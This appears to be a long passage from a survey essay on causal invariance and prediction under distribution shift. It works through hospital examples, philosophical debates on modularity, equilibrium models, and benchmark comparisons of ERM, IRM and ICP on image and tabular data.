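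If h changes instead, the average of X1·Y rises from 3 to 9, and the same calculation gives γ = 6/3 = 2, twice the true effect. This is because Y − 2X1 does not contain H. The rule 2X1 therefore has an error of 2 however much the habit varies, while the causal rule's error grows without limit. So the worst-case argument supports a non-causal rule here, although it supported the causal rule earlier. Peters and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that the environments be unconnected to the hidden variables. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) similarly treats its method as purely predictive unless additional invariance conditions hold. If h and u both rise from 1 to 4, the average-product condition gives γ = 9/6 = 1.5, but no coefficient then gives Y − γX1 the same distribution in both environments.

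In *Boosted Control Functions*, Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2026) propose a stronger notion of invariance for nonlinear models. It allows prediction in new environments even when the data cannot determine the causal function.

Another repair is to measure the confounder, even badly. The distribution of Y given X1 and H never changes in this example. Suppose a questionnaire measures H with an error of variance 0.25. A rule fitted in the original hospital using X1 and the questionnaire has an error of 1.25 where h = 4, close to the best possible 1.19. The old rule, which doesn't use the questionnaire, has an error of 2.25 there.

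*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) points out that the same problem can arise with any unobserved cause of Y, and proposes choosing predictors separately for each environment. An effect of Y can be the better predictor. For example, using the laboratory reading X2 directly as the prediction gives an error of t² regardless of the habit.

### When the target causes the features

In the earlier example of eye disease, an invariance test rejects the sign of damage as a predictor because the probability of disease given the sign depends on how common the disease is. The probability of the sign given disease status is stable. It is 90% for patients with the disease and 10% for those without it.

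This relation is enough to correct the predictions without new labels. Suppose a clinic finds the sign in 18% of its patients. If a fraction p of them have the disease, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.18, so p is 10%. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the sign has a 50% chance of having the disease. The correction fails if the clinic also has a different camera that changes how often the sign shows up in patients with the disease or in those without it.

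How much the frequencies matter depends on how ambiguous the features are. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 3 or a 5. The best guess depends on which digit is more common, even if people everywhere write each digit the same way. If every image could have come from only one digit, the frequencies would not matter, and the relation from image to digit would be as stable as the one from digit to image.

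Their own model treats both the image and its label as effects of hidden factors, such as an object's shape and its background. Desks tend to appear in offices and beds in bedrooms, but a desk in a bedroom is still a desk. For an unknown new environment, the model therefore treats shape and background as independent instead of using the association it learned. If unlabelled images from the new environment are available, it estimates the new association from them.

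An unstable feature can also be useful when combined with another. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) gives a toy example with a variable Z whose correlation with Y differs between environments. One feature is Z plus noise and the other is Y − Z plus noise. Their sum is Y plus noise, because Z cancels out. Let Y and Z have variance 1 and each noise term variance 0.25. In an environment where the correlation is 0.9, the best rule based on the first feature has an error of 0.35, and the best rule based on the sum has an error of 0.33. If the correlation falls to zero, the first rule's error rises to 1.65 and the second's stays at 0.33.

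### Selection and measurement

In the earlier example of a clinic that admits only patients with severity above zero, average severity is 0.80 if X1 = 0 and 1.29 if X1 = 1, so one unit of exposure appears to add about 0.5 instead of 1. In a clinic that admits only patients with severity above 1, average severity is 1.5 if X1 = 0. A test that compares the two clinics will reject {X1}, although the disease is the same in both. Admitting patients based on exposure alone would not cause this problem, because it leaves the distribution of Y given X1 unchanged.

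If the analyst knows the admission rule, the correction is fairly simple. At each level of exposure, the density of severity among admitted patients is the population density divided by the probability of admission. Fitting a model that uses this density recovers the slope of 1.

Measurement error has a similar effect. Suppose the hospital has no confounding but records exposure with an error of variance r. The best coefficient on recorded exposure is then s²/(s² + r). With r = 1, it is 0.5 where s² = 1 and 0.8 where s² = 4, even if every hospital uses the same questionnaire. A new hospital can find r by measuring the same patients twice, because the difference between two measurements with independent errors has variance 2r. Subtracting r from the variance of recorded exposure gives s². The hospital can then calculate its coefficient without knowing anyone's severity, provided that the effect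 of true exposure is still 1.

In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) consider nuisance attributes of images, such as the way a hospital stains its tissue slides. The independence condition that the causal features satisfy depends on how the attribute is linked to the label. If selection links them, or if the label causes the attribute, the causal features are independent of the attribute given the label. If a common cause links them, the features are independent of the attribute without conditioning on the label. Kaur et al. prove that no single condition of this kind is right in all these cases, which helps explain why methods that do well on one kind of shift do badly on another.

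They tested this on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label and whose rotation varied independently. Their method, which chooses the condition for each attribute, reached 54% accuracy in a new environment, compared with 40% for invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and 25% for empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The user has to specify how each attribute is related to the label. In general this cannot be learned from the data, but it is easier to know than the whole causal graph.

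### Inputs outside the training data

If the exposures in one hospital all lie between 0 and 1 and those in another all lie between 2 and 3, the general definition by Peters and colleagues cannot distinguish the hospitals' relations between X1 and Y. It compares the distributions of Y given X_S only at values that occur in both environments, and here there are none, so {X1} satisfies it however different the relations are. A flexible test cannot detect the difference for the same reason.

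A linear test can also make the opposite mistake and reject a true cause. Suppose average severity rises one for one with exposure up to 2 and then stays at 2. The slope is 1 in a hospital where all exposures are below 2 and 0 in one where they are all above 2, so the test rejects exposure as a cause even though the same curve holds in both. The fix is to collect data from the missing range or use knowledge of the curve's shape.

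Hidden confounders raise the same problem. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, explain that the distribution of Y given X is an average over the values of the confounder, so it changes when the frequencies of those values change. According to Reddy and colleagues, the method in that paper trains a separate predictor for each value, which requires every value in the new environment to have occurred in training.

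### The case for environment-specific relations

Reddy and colleagues, who presented their paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, go further. They argue that hidden confounding explains why ordinary training often does as well as methods designed for new environments, and that predictors should learn relations specific to each environment. Two equally large hospitals illustrate the idea:

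| | Share exposed | Ill, if exposed | Ill, if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 75% | 40% | 20% |
| Hospital B | 25% | 80% | 60% |
| Pooled | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Some hidden factor, such as poverty, makes people in B's area more likely to be ill and less likely to be exposed. Exposure does not help predict illness in the pooled data, but within each hospital it raises the risk by 20 percentage points.

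In a similar simulation by Reddy and colleagues, a regression on X alone, IRM and risk extrapolation (V-REx) all found a relation with the wrong sign. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, recovered the right sign, and adding a proxy for the confounder reduced the error further. Neither addition requires labels from a new environment. In the table, for example, the share of exposed patients indicates the kind of hospital, although it would be misleading in a new hospital where exposure and poverty were no longer linked.

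Their main theorem uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For features φ, a prediction Ŷ based on them, and the environment E, the theorem states that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

if a hidden confounder affects both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X. The first term on the right is the information that the features carry about Y within environments, and the last is the part of the features' information that the prediction fails to use. If this is right, a good predictor should make the most of the relations within each environment.

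But the theorem does not hold in general. When X causes Y, the proof relies on two inequalities:

- I(φ; E | Y) ≥ I(φ; E)
- I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | φ)

By the chain rule for mutual information, I(φ; E | Y) − I(φ; E) and I(Y; E | φ) − I(Y; E) both always equal I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y). One inequality requires this difference to be at least zero and the other at most zero, so both can hold only if the features are exactly as informative about Y in the pooled data as within environments. The two hospitals are a counterexample. Exposure carries about 0.025 bits of information about illness within each hospital and none in the pooled data, so the theorem would give 0 = 0.025. The proof for the case where Y causes X has the same problem with the inequalities reversed.

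The advice can still be good for a predictor that has information about the environment, as the hospital example also shows. The theorem doesn't prove this for predictors that use only X.

Reddy and colleagues also compared methods on real tabular data, including data on hospital readmissions, food stamps and unemployment. They grouped the features as Nastl and Hardt did in their study of 16 prediction tasks. The table gives average percentage accuracy in new environments. XGBoost, a boosting method, adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. GroupDRO minimises the worst loss among the training environments.

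| Method | Causal features | Plus arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| GroupDRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For every method except IRM, nearly all the improvement came from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features lowered accuracy slightly for three of the five methods. Where they raised it, the reason may be that the short list leaves out real causes, rather than that non-causal features help.

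IRM's low scores are also weak evidence against invariance as a goal. Even after tuning, its accuracy on the diabetes data averaged 43% in the training environments, compared with 88% for an ordinary network, so it had failed to learn the task.

The evidence for hidden confounding in these datasets is weak too. Reddy and colleagues infer it from shifts in the distributions of X, Y, X given Y, and Y given X. In the running example, changes in s² and t² shift all four without any hidden variable. For seven of the eight datasets, they also estimate that the environment carries about 2 bits of information about Y once X is known, which is impossible because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit.

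### Why boosting might do well

A companion paper tries to explain the success of boosting. Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, argue that boosting finds suitable environments by itself and predicts well within them. They call a prediction α-predictive sufficient if

I(Y − Ŷ; E | Ŷ) ≤ α,

so that, among cases with the same prediction, the error reveals little about the environment. Once Ŷ is known, the error determines Y, so this is the same as I(Y; E | Ŷ) ≤ α. With α = 0, it is the invariance assumption applied to the prediction itself. Boosting would then succeed by reaching an approximate invariance, not by doing without it.

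They prove that boosting reaches any chosen α after a finite number of trees if each tree adds at least a fixed amount of information about Y beyond what the earlier trees provide. This is a strong assumption. In the pooled data from the two hospitals, exposure carries no information about illness, so no tree based on exposure alone could satisfy it. They also prove that boosting can resolve most of the uncertainty about the confounder, assuming that the predictions carry enough information about it.

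*Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. Because boosting is flexible, it can fit patterns that come from a hidden confounder and lose accuracy when the confounding changes. The paper proposes slowing learning along the directions in which the predictors vary most, where a confounder that affects many predictors at once should be most visible.

### Whether these cases count against invariance

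Defenders can reply that each of these cases violates an assumption they state openly. Peters and colleagues assume that no intervention affects the target or a hidden confounder. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) lists similar assumptions for predicting age from biological data, and warns against equating robustness in new environments with causal knowledge. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) says that ICP should be conservative when its assumptions fail.

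This is a mostly convincing defence of ICP as a way to find causes. In the examples with the new guideline and the habit, ICP returns nothing instead of a false cause. But a hospital that needs a prediction can't use an empty answer, and some breaches of invariance go undetected, as when the exposures in two hospitals don't overlap.

Most of the repairs also rely on something that stays the same, such as severity before doctors apply a threshold, the sign given the disease, or severity given both exposure and habit. It is hard to know which of these to rely on, because different breaches of invariance can look identical in the data. A rise in the slope from 1.5 to 1.8 could mean that the habit varies more or that exposure has become more harmful. If the habit varies more, a questionnaire about it would largely fix the predictions, but if exposure has become more harmful, the hospital needs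 new data on how exposure now affects severity.

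## When mechanisms are not independent

In most of these cases, each mechanism could still change without affecting the others, as the principle of independent causal mechanisms (ICM) requires. But philosophers, economists and statisticians have described many systems that seem to violate this requirement. As with the earlier budget cut, a prediction of Y can still work in such a system because it requires only one stable relation.

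### Changing one causal law at a time

Philosophers call a system of causal equations modular if it is possible to disrupt any one equation without disrupting the others. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defend a related condition by arguing that it is implicit in the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Woodward sets out the case for modularity in his chapter of *Nancy Cartwright's Philosophy of Science* (Hartmann, Hoefer and Bovens, 2008). It has two premises:

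1. In a correct and complete causal model, each equation represents a distinct mechanism.
2. Two mechanisms are distinct only if it is possible, in principle, to change either one without changing the other.

It follows that a correct and complete model is modular. Woodward supports this with the example of air pressure, which affects both a barometer and the weather. Suppose holding the barometer's needle still always changed how air pressure leads to storms. Storms would then respond to the needle, so a model with no arrow from the needle to storms would be incomplete.

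Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, replies with the example of a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves, pushing up the rack and breaking the electrical circuit. A bolt joins the rack to the lever, so nothing can move the rack in a working toaster without moving the lever. Yet the lever clearly causes the rack to move. Cartwright concludes that causation does not require modularity.

An obvious objection is that one could remove the bolt. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of the design that makes the toaster's causal laws hold, not one of the causes at work in it. She argues that it is meaningless to ask whether levers move racks without a particular design. Woodward responds that it doesn't matter whether the altered device is still the same kind of toaster, because modularity requires only that the rack can move separately, and unbolting it allows that.

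Woodward seems right about the toaster, but his reply concerns which changes are possible, and prediction depends on which changes actually occur between environments. If the manufacturer redesigns the lever, the laws for the rack and the circuit may change together, even though a customer with a screwdriver could have changed one without the other.

The carburetor in Cartwright's *Causation* is a harder case. Cartwright gives four equations for the flow of air and gasoline into the chamber, and their coefficients all depend on the chamber's geometry. Widening the narrow part of the air passage would let more air through, but it would also change the pressure drop that sucks gasoline out of the nozzle. Engineers deliberately use one shape for several jobs because separate parts would waste space and material.

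Pearl (2007) replies in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright* that one can overrule an equation without changing its coefficients. A flow regulator on the tube that supplies the gasoline would set the flow without altering the chamber. Similarly, two falling objects are subject to the same gravity, but catching one does not affect the other.

This is a good defence of hard interventions, but the ICM principle also covers soft ones. If both objects are taken to the Moon, each takes 1.57 seconds to fall two metres instead of 0.64, so measuring one object's falling time reveals the change in the other's. The natural solution is to include gravity as a variable, because height, gravity and falling time are related in the same way in both places. If nobody has measured gravity, one object's falling time still predicts the other's very well, although neither causes the other. This prediction fails only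 if someone interferes with one of the objects. Likewise, a model of one carburetor can remain accurate at every pedal position, but a new design requires either new data or a model that includes the carburetor's geometry.

Cartwright also points out that if causation required modularity, nobody could build a bomb that cannot be defused, or seal a device so well that interfering with one part affected all the others. Woodward requires only that separate interventions make sense in principle, even if nobody can perform them. But he concedes that there may be real exceptions and suggests treating modularity as a default assumption, like the visual system's assumption that light comes from above. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) also acknowledge that Cartwright exposed gaps in their original argument, and they reconstruct it. A default assumption justifies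 trying a method that relies on independent mechanisms, but not trusting it in a particular system without checking.

### People who respond to policy

People can link two mechanisms by reacting to one of them. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such reactions undermined the models that governments used to evaluate policies. Economists had estimated from past data how households and firms behave, but this behaviour depends on what people expect the government to do. A new policy can therefore change the equations that economists use to predict its effects.

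One of Lucas's examples was the relation between inflation and unemployment. In a simplified version, let Y be employment relative to its normal level, in percentage points, and suppose that only unexpected inflation raises it:

Y = inflation − expected inflation + noise.

If inflation has averaged 2% and people expect 2%, a regression on past data gives Y = inflation − 2. If the government raises inflation to 5% and people come to expect it, the relation becomes Y = inflation − 5 and the average gain in employment is zero. A government relying on the old regression might have expected a gain of three points. Although it changed only its inflation policy, the relation between inflation and employment also changed.

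The usual reply is to look for a deeper, stable relation, such as people's goals or how they form expectations. Here, the distribution of Y given both actual and expected inflation is the same under both policies, so a stable predictor is available if someone measures expectations. If nobody does, a country's average inflation can substitute for them, much as summary statistics helped in the simulation by Reddy and colleagues. This works only while people expect inflation to match its average. If they believe an announcement that inflation will rise, their expectations will change before the average does.

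Pearl argues that economic equations are mostly modular, because one can change what people know without changing how they make decisions. To study the effect of gender on hiring, for example, an experimenter can change what employers believe about an applicant's gender. This assumption is plausible for a small experiment that employers don't notice. If every employer knew that applications might be disguised, they might judge applicants differently. The economist James Heckman, whom Pearl quotes, worries that shutting down one equation might change the parameters of others. Pearl calls this fear illusory, but Lucas's example suggests that it is reasonable when people know about the policy.

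### Systems at rest

Feedback can produce similar adjustments without anyone forming expectations. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) simulates a bathtub, a viral infection with an immune response, and a chemical reaction network. Each system can show perfect adaptation, meaning that some quantity returns to its original value after a lasting disturbance.

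Suppose that water flows into the bathtub at a constant 6 litres a minute and drains at a rate equal to the size of the drain multiplied by the depth of the water, in suitable units. The depth stops changing when outflow equals inflow.

| | Depth | Outflow |
|---|---|---|
| Drain size 1, at rest | 6 | 6 |
| Drain size 2, just after the change | 6 | 12 |
| Drain size 2, at rest | 3 | 6 |
| Drain size 2, with depth held at 6 | 6 | 12 |

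In data from bathtubs whose water level is steady, outflow always equals inflow, and depth equals outflow divided by drain size. This suggests that inflow causes outflow, and that outflow and drain size cause depth. Depth then appears to affect nothing, so if the inflow is 6 and the drain size is 2, holding the depth at 6 should leave the outflow at 6. But the outflow rises to 12. The intervention seemed to replace only the equation for depth, but it also made the equation for outflow false, because outflow no longer equals inflow.

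Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, compares intervening in a causal model of a settled system with intervening in the changing system and then letting it settle. Dash proves that the two procedures do not always give the same model, and argues that systems where they differ are common. Some interventions even leave the system with no resting state. For example, gas in a cylinder can support a piston because its pressure falls as the piston rises. If the upward force no longer depends on the piston's height, nothing brings the piston to rest.

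In *Learning Causal Models That Make Correct Manipulation Predictions With Time Series Data*, Voortman, Dash and Druzdzel (2010) conclude that most existing methods for learning causal graphs are unreliable for predicting the effects of interventions. They propose a method that learns from measurements over time instead.

Later work by Joris Mooij and colleagues identifies more precisely what goes wrong. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) explains that intervening and letting the system settle can be done in either order if one keeps track of which equation the intervention replaces. The trouble comes from reading the graph off the independences in data from systems at rest. The bathtub has two equations at rest:

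- outflow = inflow
- outflow = drain size × depth

The first equation comes from the process that changes the depth, so holding the depth fixed replaces that equation and leaves the second intact, which correctly gives an outflow of 12. But the graph learned from data collected while the system is at rest attaches the second equation to depth, and replacing that equation instead gives the wrong answer, 6.

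A defender of independent mechanisms can say that the mechanisms were independent and that the analyst mistook relations between equilibrium values for mechanisms. Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, is more willing to accept the learned graph. He argues that a model for a variable that someone holds fixed and a model for one that is free to vary can be incompatible but equally adequate. This seems right for prediction, as long as the analyst knows whether the variable is held fixed or free to vary in the new environment.

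The bathtub still has stable predictors. At equilibrium, inflow predicts outflow perfectly, whatever the drain size. If the environments differed in inflow and drain size but nobody recorded drain size, invariant causal prediction (ICP) would return inflow. The prediction from inflow fails while the water level is adjusting or if someone holds the level fixed. Predicting outflow from drain size and depth works in all four rows of the table.

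### Variables that mix different causes

Sometimes a mechanism seems to change because the variable is badly chosen. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives a hypothetical example in which researchers record total cholesterol without knowing that it has two components. LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
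|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

If a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the risk of disease could be 10% or 80%, depending on how the doctor does it. The average risk in the population is 48%. A randomised trial of one drug would produce a single estimate of the risk, and its results would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on the disease.

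The same ambiguity affects prediction without any treatment. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. Among those with medium total cholesterol, 61% have heart disease. In a second population that differs only in that 60% have high HDL, the figure would be 32%. The apparent mechanism from total cholesterol to heart disease therefore changes with the distribution of HDL.

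Replacing total cholesterol with its two components, HDL and LDL, solves the problem, because the risk given HDL and LDL is the same in both populations. This is a defense of the ICM principle, but it requires discovering the components first. Until the mix of HDL and LDL changes, total cholesterol remains a stable predictor, so an invariance test finds no instability.

A mixed variable can also be adequate for one target but not for another. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching medium total cholesterol give a 30% risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol is then enough to predict heart disease, even after an intervention. But HDL also causes another disease, whose risk is 90% if HDL is high and 20% if it is low, so setting total cholesterol still has an ambiguous effect on that disease.

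Spirtes and Scheines suggest reporting the whole range of possible effects or answering "can't tell". This caution means that fewer questions get a definite answer. In their first example, they consider 12 questions about the effect of one measured variable on another. Allowing for ambiguous interventions changes four of the answers from "none" to "can't tell".

### Many small changes at once

All these replies depend on finding some deeper relation that stays the same. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, consider environments that may have no such relation. Their motivating example is a set of research teams that follow the same protocol but each make many small, unintended errors. Sparse mechanism shift would describe such differences poorly, because every part of the distribution changes slightly.

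In their model, the new environment's population consists of m equally large cells, and each training environment multiplies the size of each cell by a random factor. The average of any quantity then shifts by a random amount that is approximately normal when m is large. For the average of Y among patients whose predictors lie in some group A, the variance of the shift is about

(σ²/m) × Var(Y | A) / P(A),

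where σ² is the variance of the random factors divided by their squared mean. The shift is therefore larger for rare groups and when Y is harder to predict. With σ² = 1 and m = 1,000, it is as if each hospital's population were itself a random sample of 1,000 people. Recording a million patients there would not remove the error.

No set of predictors is exactly invariant in this model, but many relations are nearly invariant. If Y has variance 1 within a group that contains a tenth of all patients, the group's average Y typically shifts by about 0.1, which raises the squared error of the old prediction from 1 to about 1.01. With enough data, ICP would again reject a useful predictor.

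The causes of Y also have no special status. For linear regression, the extra error from the shift is proportional to the noise variance times the number of coefficients. In the running example with t² = 0.25, this product is 1 for X1 alone and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for both predictors. Adding the laboratory reading therefore makes the prediction more accurate and less sensitive to the shift, the opposite of what happens when only the machine changes.

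Jeong and Rothenhäusler give each training environment a weight and minimise the weighted average loss, instead of searching for invariant predictors. Suppose two training hospitals differ from a new hospital by independent random shifts, with variances in the ratio 1 to 4. Weighting them equally gives an extra error proportional to 1.25, and using only the closer hospital gives 1. The best weights, 80% on the closer hospital and 20% on the other, give 0.8.

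The analyst can estimate these weights without any labels from the new environment, because the model implies that the same pattern of similarity between environments applies to every quantity. The analyst can choose weights that make the weighted average of the predictors in the training data match their average in the new environment, and then use the same weights to predict Y.

This conflicts with the ICM principle. If exposure causes disease, the principle implies that similar exposure in two hospitals is no evidence that exposure has similar effects there, whereas in the dense-shift model it is. A defender could reply that the hospitals have a common history, such as shared staff or overlapping patients, and that the principle does not imply independence when mechanisms have a common cause. This may resolve the conflict, but an analyst who ignored the shared history would still lose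 useful information.

The evidence for the model comes partly from gene activity in 44 human tissues. Jeong and Rothenhäusler treated each tissue as an environment and measured how strongly 1,000 random pairs of genes varied together in each. For some pairs of tissues, these measurements lay close to a straight line, as the model predicts for related environments. The line explained 71% of the variation for one pair of tissues but only 2% for another. When they approximated the brain's cortex by a weighted combination of four other tissues, the frontal cortex received a weight of 0.78, the cerebellum 0.17, and two kinds of fat tissue almost nothing. Diagnostic plots showed no clear departure from the model.

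They also predicted income in other US states from census data on California and Puerto Rico, choosing weights by comparing the shares of about 500 occupations. For Texas, adding data from Puerto Rico improved the predictions at first. As they added more, the error stayed low with the new method but rose with equal weights and with a standard method that weights each person by how typical their predictors are of the new state. For Washington State, the new method gave Puerto Rico almost no weight, while the other two methods became less accurate as data from Puerto Rico were added.

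These results are good evidence that similarity in the predictors can indicate which datasets to trust. They are weaker evidence that every mechanism shifts at random, because a few large differences between Puerto Rico and Washington could also explain why the Puerto Rican data were unhelpful. The income experiment included no method that searches for invariant relations, so it doesn't show which approach predicts better.

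Weighting whole datasets can also fail when shifts are sparse. If two hospitals have the same exposure but different laboratory machines, matching on exposure may give all the weight to the hospital with the wrong machine. The weighted rule may then be unstable, even though X1 alone is still a stable predictor. Jeong and Rothenhäusler expect some real shifts to combine both types, and leave methods for these to future work.

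## Tests on real data from different domains

Jeong and Rothenhäusler's income experiment did not include methods that search for invariant relations. Most studies that do include them have found that ordinary training on all available predictors does at least as well in new environments. This may be evidence against the assumptions or only against the methods, depending on why it happens.

### The image benchmark

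*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared many methods for learning from several environments, including IRM and risk extrapolation. On a range of image datasets, no method consistently did better than ERM.

Researchers continued to use the DomainBed test software. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports the following percentage accuracies on pictures in four styles. Each column gives the accuracy on one style after training on the other three.

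| Method | Art | Clipart | Product photos | Real photos | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.2 | 48.7 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 60.6 |
| IRM | 49.7 | 46.8 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 58.0 |
| GroupDRO | 52.6 | 48.2 | 69.9 | 71.5 | 60.6 |
| CORAL | 55.1 | 49.7 | 71.8 | 73.1 | 62.4 |

IRM is the worst of the four methods on every style. CORAL, which makes the means and covariances of a network's features similar across environments, beats ERM by about two points.

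These results are mainly evidence against the methods. People recognise a chair in a drawing as easily as in a photograph, so some stable relation between picture and label presumably exists, and IRM didn't find it.

### Sixteen tasks with labelled causes

With tables of personal data, one can ask experts which columns are causes and test those columns directly. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research, government sources and a doctor's advice to label the features:

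- A feature is causal if it almost certainly affects the target and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- It is arguably causal if it is causal, if it affects the target but the target may also affect it, or if an effect on the target is plausible but uncertain.
- It is anticausal if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue for.

For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anticausal.

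The table describes two of the tasks. The arguably causal features include the causal ones.

| | Income | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Target | earns at least $56,000 | has a diagnosis |
| Training data | eight US regions | white respondents |
| New environment | New England | respondents of other races |
| Records | 1,664,500 | 1,444,176 |
| All features | 23 | 25 |
| Arguably causal | 15 | 17 |
| Causal | 4 | 4 |
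| Anticausal | 3 | 6 |
| Loss of accuracy if one always predicts the commoner outcome | 7.7 points | 4.7 points |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and methods designed for robustness. On the eight tasks with at least two large enough training environments, they also ran five causally motivated methods, including IRM and risk extrapolation. They tried 50 settings of each method and kept the most accurate one on held-out data from the training environments, so they didn't use the new environment for tuning. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

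In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, up to statistical error. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and those with the causal features came last. The choice of features mattered much more in some tasks than in others. For diabetes, the plotted accuracies in the new environment differ by less than 1.5 percentage points, even including a constant prediction, while for income they differ by up to about 20 points.

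When moved to a new environment, causal predictors lost significantly more accuracy than models that used all the features in seven tasks. They lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, where they predicted that every patient would survive.

The loss of accuracy is a poor test of invariance, however. Suppose a disease affects 40% of exposed people and 10% of unexposed people in every domain. The best guess for any individual is "healthy", which is right 82.5% of the time where a quarter of people are exposed and 67.5% of the time where three quarters are. Accuracy falls by 15 points even though the mechanism hasn't changed.

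The causally motivated methods never did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt suggest that these methods may have found something like the causal features, or predicted badly.

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) could run on six tasks. It rejected every set of features in four of them, and in a fifth, predicting voting, it found no causes. For unemployment, it returned two features as causes, a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the previous week. Whether someone worked that week is plainly an effect of unemployment, so ICP's guarantee against false causes failed on this task.

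The four rejections suggest that exact invariance is rare in such data, but they don't show how large the departures from it are. The ICP income sample had about 121,000 records, and a test on a sample that large can reject invariance even when the relations differ too little across environments to affect predictions.

### Why all the features did better

At least four explanations are possible, and they have different consequences for the assumptions:

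| Explanation | Is there an invariant set? | What would improve predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The data lack some causes of the target | perhaps not among the recorded features | measuring more causes or proxies for them |
| The target's own mechanism changed | probably not | labelled cases from the new environment |
| The effects of the target are stable | yes, and it includes effects | keeping those effects |
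| The shifts are mild | perhaps only approximately | ordinary training is already good enough |

Only the first two conflict with the premises for predicting from the parents. The only thing in the theory that the others conflict with is the hope that causes alone will predict best.

#### Missing causes

Nastl and Hardt label five of the 7,491 features in the data on hospital deaths as causal, including age and sex. These five are very unlikely to include every cause of death in hospital. The theory predicts a stable relation only when a model conditions on all the parents of the target, so it does not apply to a model that uses a patient's age but not the illness. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features often did little more than predict the more common outcome.

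The arguably causal features are a fairer test because they probably include more of the target's parents. Models using them were still less accurate than models using all the features, but in 15 tasks the difference between the two models' losses of accuracy in the new environment was not statistically significant.

Some of the useful non-causal features look like proxies for missing causes. Removing the state where someone lives from the features made predictions of high blood pressure worse, and removing the hospital did the same for sepsis. Nastl and Hardt explain that states differ in social and economic conditions and hospitals treat populations with different risks. This is good evidence that the recorded causes are incomplete.

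They also checked whether mistakes in labelling features as causal could explain their results, by removing single causal features, adding single features to the arguably causal ones, and trying 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. A subset clearly beat the full set of features in only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer an online exercise correctly. Leaving out the skill the exercise tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy in new schools.

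This is odd, because the skill is surely a cause of getting the answer right. The mix of skills differed greatly between schools, so the models may have had too little data on some of them. Whatever the explanation, the exception doesn't support the case for causal features.

The checks make it unlikely that a single labelling mistake explains the results. They can't show the effect of a cause that nobody recorded, and 500 subsets are a small sample of the roughly eight million possible for income.

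#### Changes in the target's own mechanism

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks where using all the features had the largest advantage. Nastl and Hardt had measured how much each feature's relation to the target changed between environments. Many of the features with the largest changes were ones Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth in the income task. For many non-causal features, the relation changed little or not at all.

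Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels are wrong or that there are unmeasured confounders. This corrects the claim that the study tested stable causal predictors. If the relation between the causes and the target changes, the theory gives no reason to expect those causes to predict well.

But the changes could have other explanations. The relation between the target and one cause can change even if the relation between the target and all its causes together stays the same, as in the earlier example of a hospital with older patients.

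The measure of change is also hard to interpret. It ranges from 0.01 to 47 billion across the 16 tasks, so a feature's score may depend partly on its units or number of categories.

The choice of environments suggests a simpler reason to doubt that the target's mechanism stayed the same. Nastl and Hardt trained their models of high blood pressure on people of normal weight or below and tested them on overweight people, but they label obesity as arguably a cause of high blood pressure. They also trained models of unemployment on people with a high school diploma and tested them on people without one, and education plausibly affects unemployment. In both tasks, the variable that defines the environments probably affects the target, which the invariance assumption allows only if the predictors capture that effect.

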